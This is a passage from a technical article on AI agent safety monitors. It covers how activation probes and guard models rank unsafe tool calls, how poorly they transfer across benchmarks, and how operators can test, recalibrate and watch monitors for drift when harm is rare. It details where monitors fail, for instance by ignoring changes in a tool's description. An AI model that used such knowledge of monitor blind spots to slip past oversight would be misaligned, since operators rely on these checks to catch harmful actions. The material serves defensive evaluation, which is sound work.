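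The models' activations nevertheless distinguished unsafe members of the pairs from safe ones. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson subtracted the average activations for safe members from the average for unsafe members and used the difference as a direction for ranking held-out pairs. It ranked up to 94% correctly in the guards and 98% in general-purpose models. As a control, they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls. The ranking against the safe version was then only 54% correct, which indicates that the direction does not simply react to any damaged schema.

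Nobody reran the trajectories after the edits, so the label "unsafe" refers to the hazard that the benchmark defines, not to actual damage. If the tool behind the vague schema works as before, an identical call has identical consequences. The experiment tests whether a monitor's verdict depends on the tool's description, and the guards' verdicts didn't. Their scores could therefore also stay the same when a description changes because the tool does, such as from "moves to recycle bin" to "deletes permanently".

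Reading the activations doesn't solve the transfer problem either. Jiao and Anderson trained a probe on six benchmarks of agent trajectories, then repeated the training with each benchmark left out in turn. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe trajectories. On a balanced benchmark, random guessing gives a score of about 50.

| Test benchmark | Included in training | Left out |
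|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 |

The probe's lead over the best guard shrank from 18.4 points to 1.5, though a more elaborate version kept a lead of 4.6. The largest drop was on TraceSafe, the source of the schema pairs, so the probe seems to learn each benchmark's definition of danger.

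Some of the loss may come from a shift in the scale of the probe's scores, since the probe used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Choosing a threshold for each benchmark from its own labelled data raised one guard's score on TraceSafe from 34.7 to 64.9. Macro-F1 at a single threshold can't distinguish a bad ranking from a good ranking with a misplaced threshold, so a transfer test should report AUROC as well.

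### Testing on whole tools and environments

A random split of an operator's logs puts calls to the same tool, on the same server, in both the training and the test set, so it measures how well the monitor does on tools and servers it has already seen. To test the monitor on an unfamiliar payment service, the operator has to leave out every payment call, fit the monitor and its correction on the rest, and test on the payment calls. The operator should repeat this for each tool and each environment. Jiao and Anderson chose their probe's settings similarly, by leaving out one training benchmark at a time, which favours settings that transfer.

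For each tool left out, the operator can compare three versions of the score on the same test calls:

1. The old score and correction, unchanged.
2. The old correction with a new intercept.
3. A full refit on labelled calls to the new tool.

If the unchanged version does as well as the full refit, both ranking and scale have transferred. If a new intercept closes most of the gap in Brier score, the shift was roughly uniform, as it is when only the base rate changes. If only the full refit helps, the score relates to harm differently for this tool. Refitting and testing must use separate labelled calls. Results should also be reported separately for each tool, since an average would have hidden GPT-5 mini's result in Cao's audit.

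Refitting the intercept is simple because it involves only one number, whereas fitting a slope also requires harms at both high and low scores. With log loss, the best intercept makes the corrected probabilities of the labelled calls add up to the number of harms among them. If the old correction predicts 4 harms in 1,000 payments and 20 occur, the operator raises the intercept until the probabilities add up to 20.

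Estimating a usable intercept for a new tool takes about 20 labelled harms from that tool, but checking for a large error takes less data. Suppose the monitor predicts a 2% risk for a new tool. If the true risk is 6%, 150 labelled calls will contain nine harms on average instead of three. An operator who raises an alarm at seven or more harms would catch the error about 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if the 2% prediction were correct. For a predicted risk of 0.1%, the same check takes 3,000 calls.

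Tests in an isolated copy of the environment can supply some of the missing examples of harm. The operator can set up 40 payments, 20 of them harmful, to check whether the score still separates harmful payments from harmless ones. The base-rate formula then adjusts the result to the rate of harm in ordinary use. But the test cases must resemble real harms, and that rate still has to be estimated from ordinary use.

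### Noticing drift when harm is rare

A monitor that passes these tests can become miscalibrated later. The most reliable sign is a mismatch between the number of harms it predicted and the number that happened. An operator can check for this every week by adding up the monitor's stated probabilities for the calls that ran and comparing the sum with the number of actual harms. However, repeating the check every week makes it more likely that chance alone will eventually cause a false alarm.

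The betting method that Kotte used for fixed limits avoids this problem and adapts easily to stated probabilities. The operator starts with a total of 1. For each call with stated probability *q*, let *q*′ be the probability with three times the odds. The operator multiplies the total by *q*′/*q* after a harm and by (1−*q*′)/(1−*q*) after a harmless call. If the stated probabilities are right, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it. If the true risk is three times the stated one and harm is rare, the total reaches 20 after about seven harms on average, or about 2,300 calls at a stated risk of 0.1%.

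Seven harms may be far too many when an agent handles payments or backups, so the operator needs to track a more frequent event that tends to go with harm, such as a user undoing an action or a recipient returning money. These events give earlier warning, but their relation to harm can also change.

Monitoring the inputs requires no outcome data, but it shows only whether the inputs have changed, not whether the probabilities are still calibrated. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, points out that any monitor based on input features will also react to large but harmless changes. Such a monitor can also miss a dangerous change. If the delete command stops using the recycle bin, deletions become permanent, but the agent's requests look the same as before. *ToolChain-CRC*'s margin for drift has the same limitation to the extent that it depends on how much the trajectories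 have changed.

Watching the tools makes more sense for changes of this kind. An operator can record each tool's version and schema, and run a fixed set of harmless test calls every day, such as deleting a dummy file and then trying to restore it. If the restore fails, the operator learns before anyone loses a file that the old probabilities for deletions no longer apply. Until new labels arrive, the operator can send deletions to a person for review.
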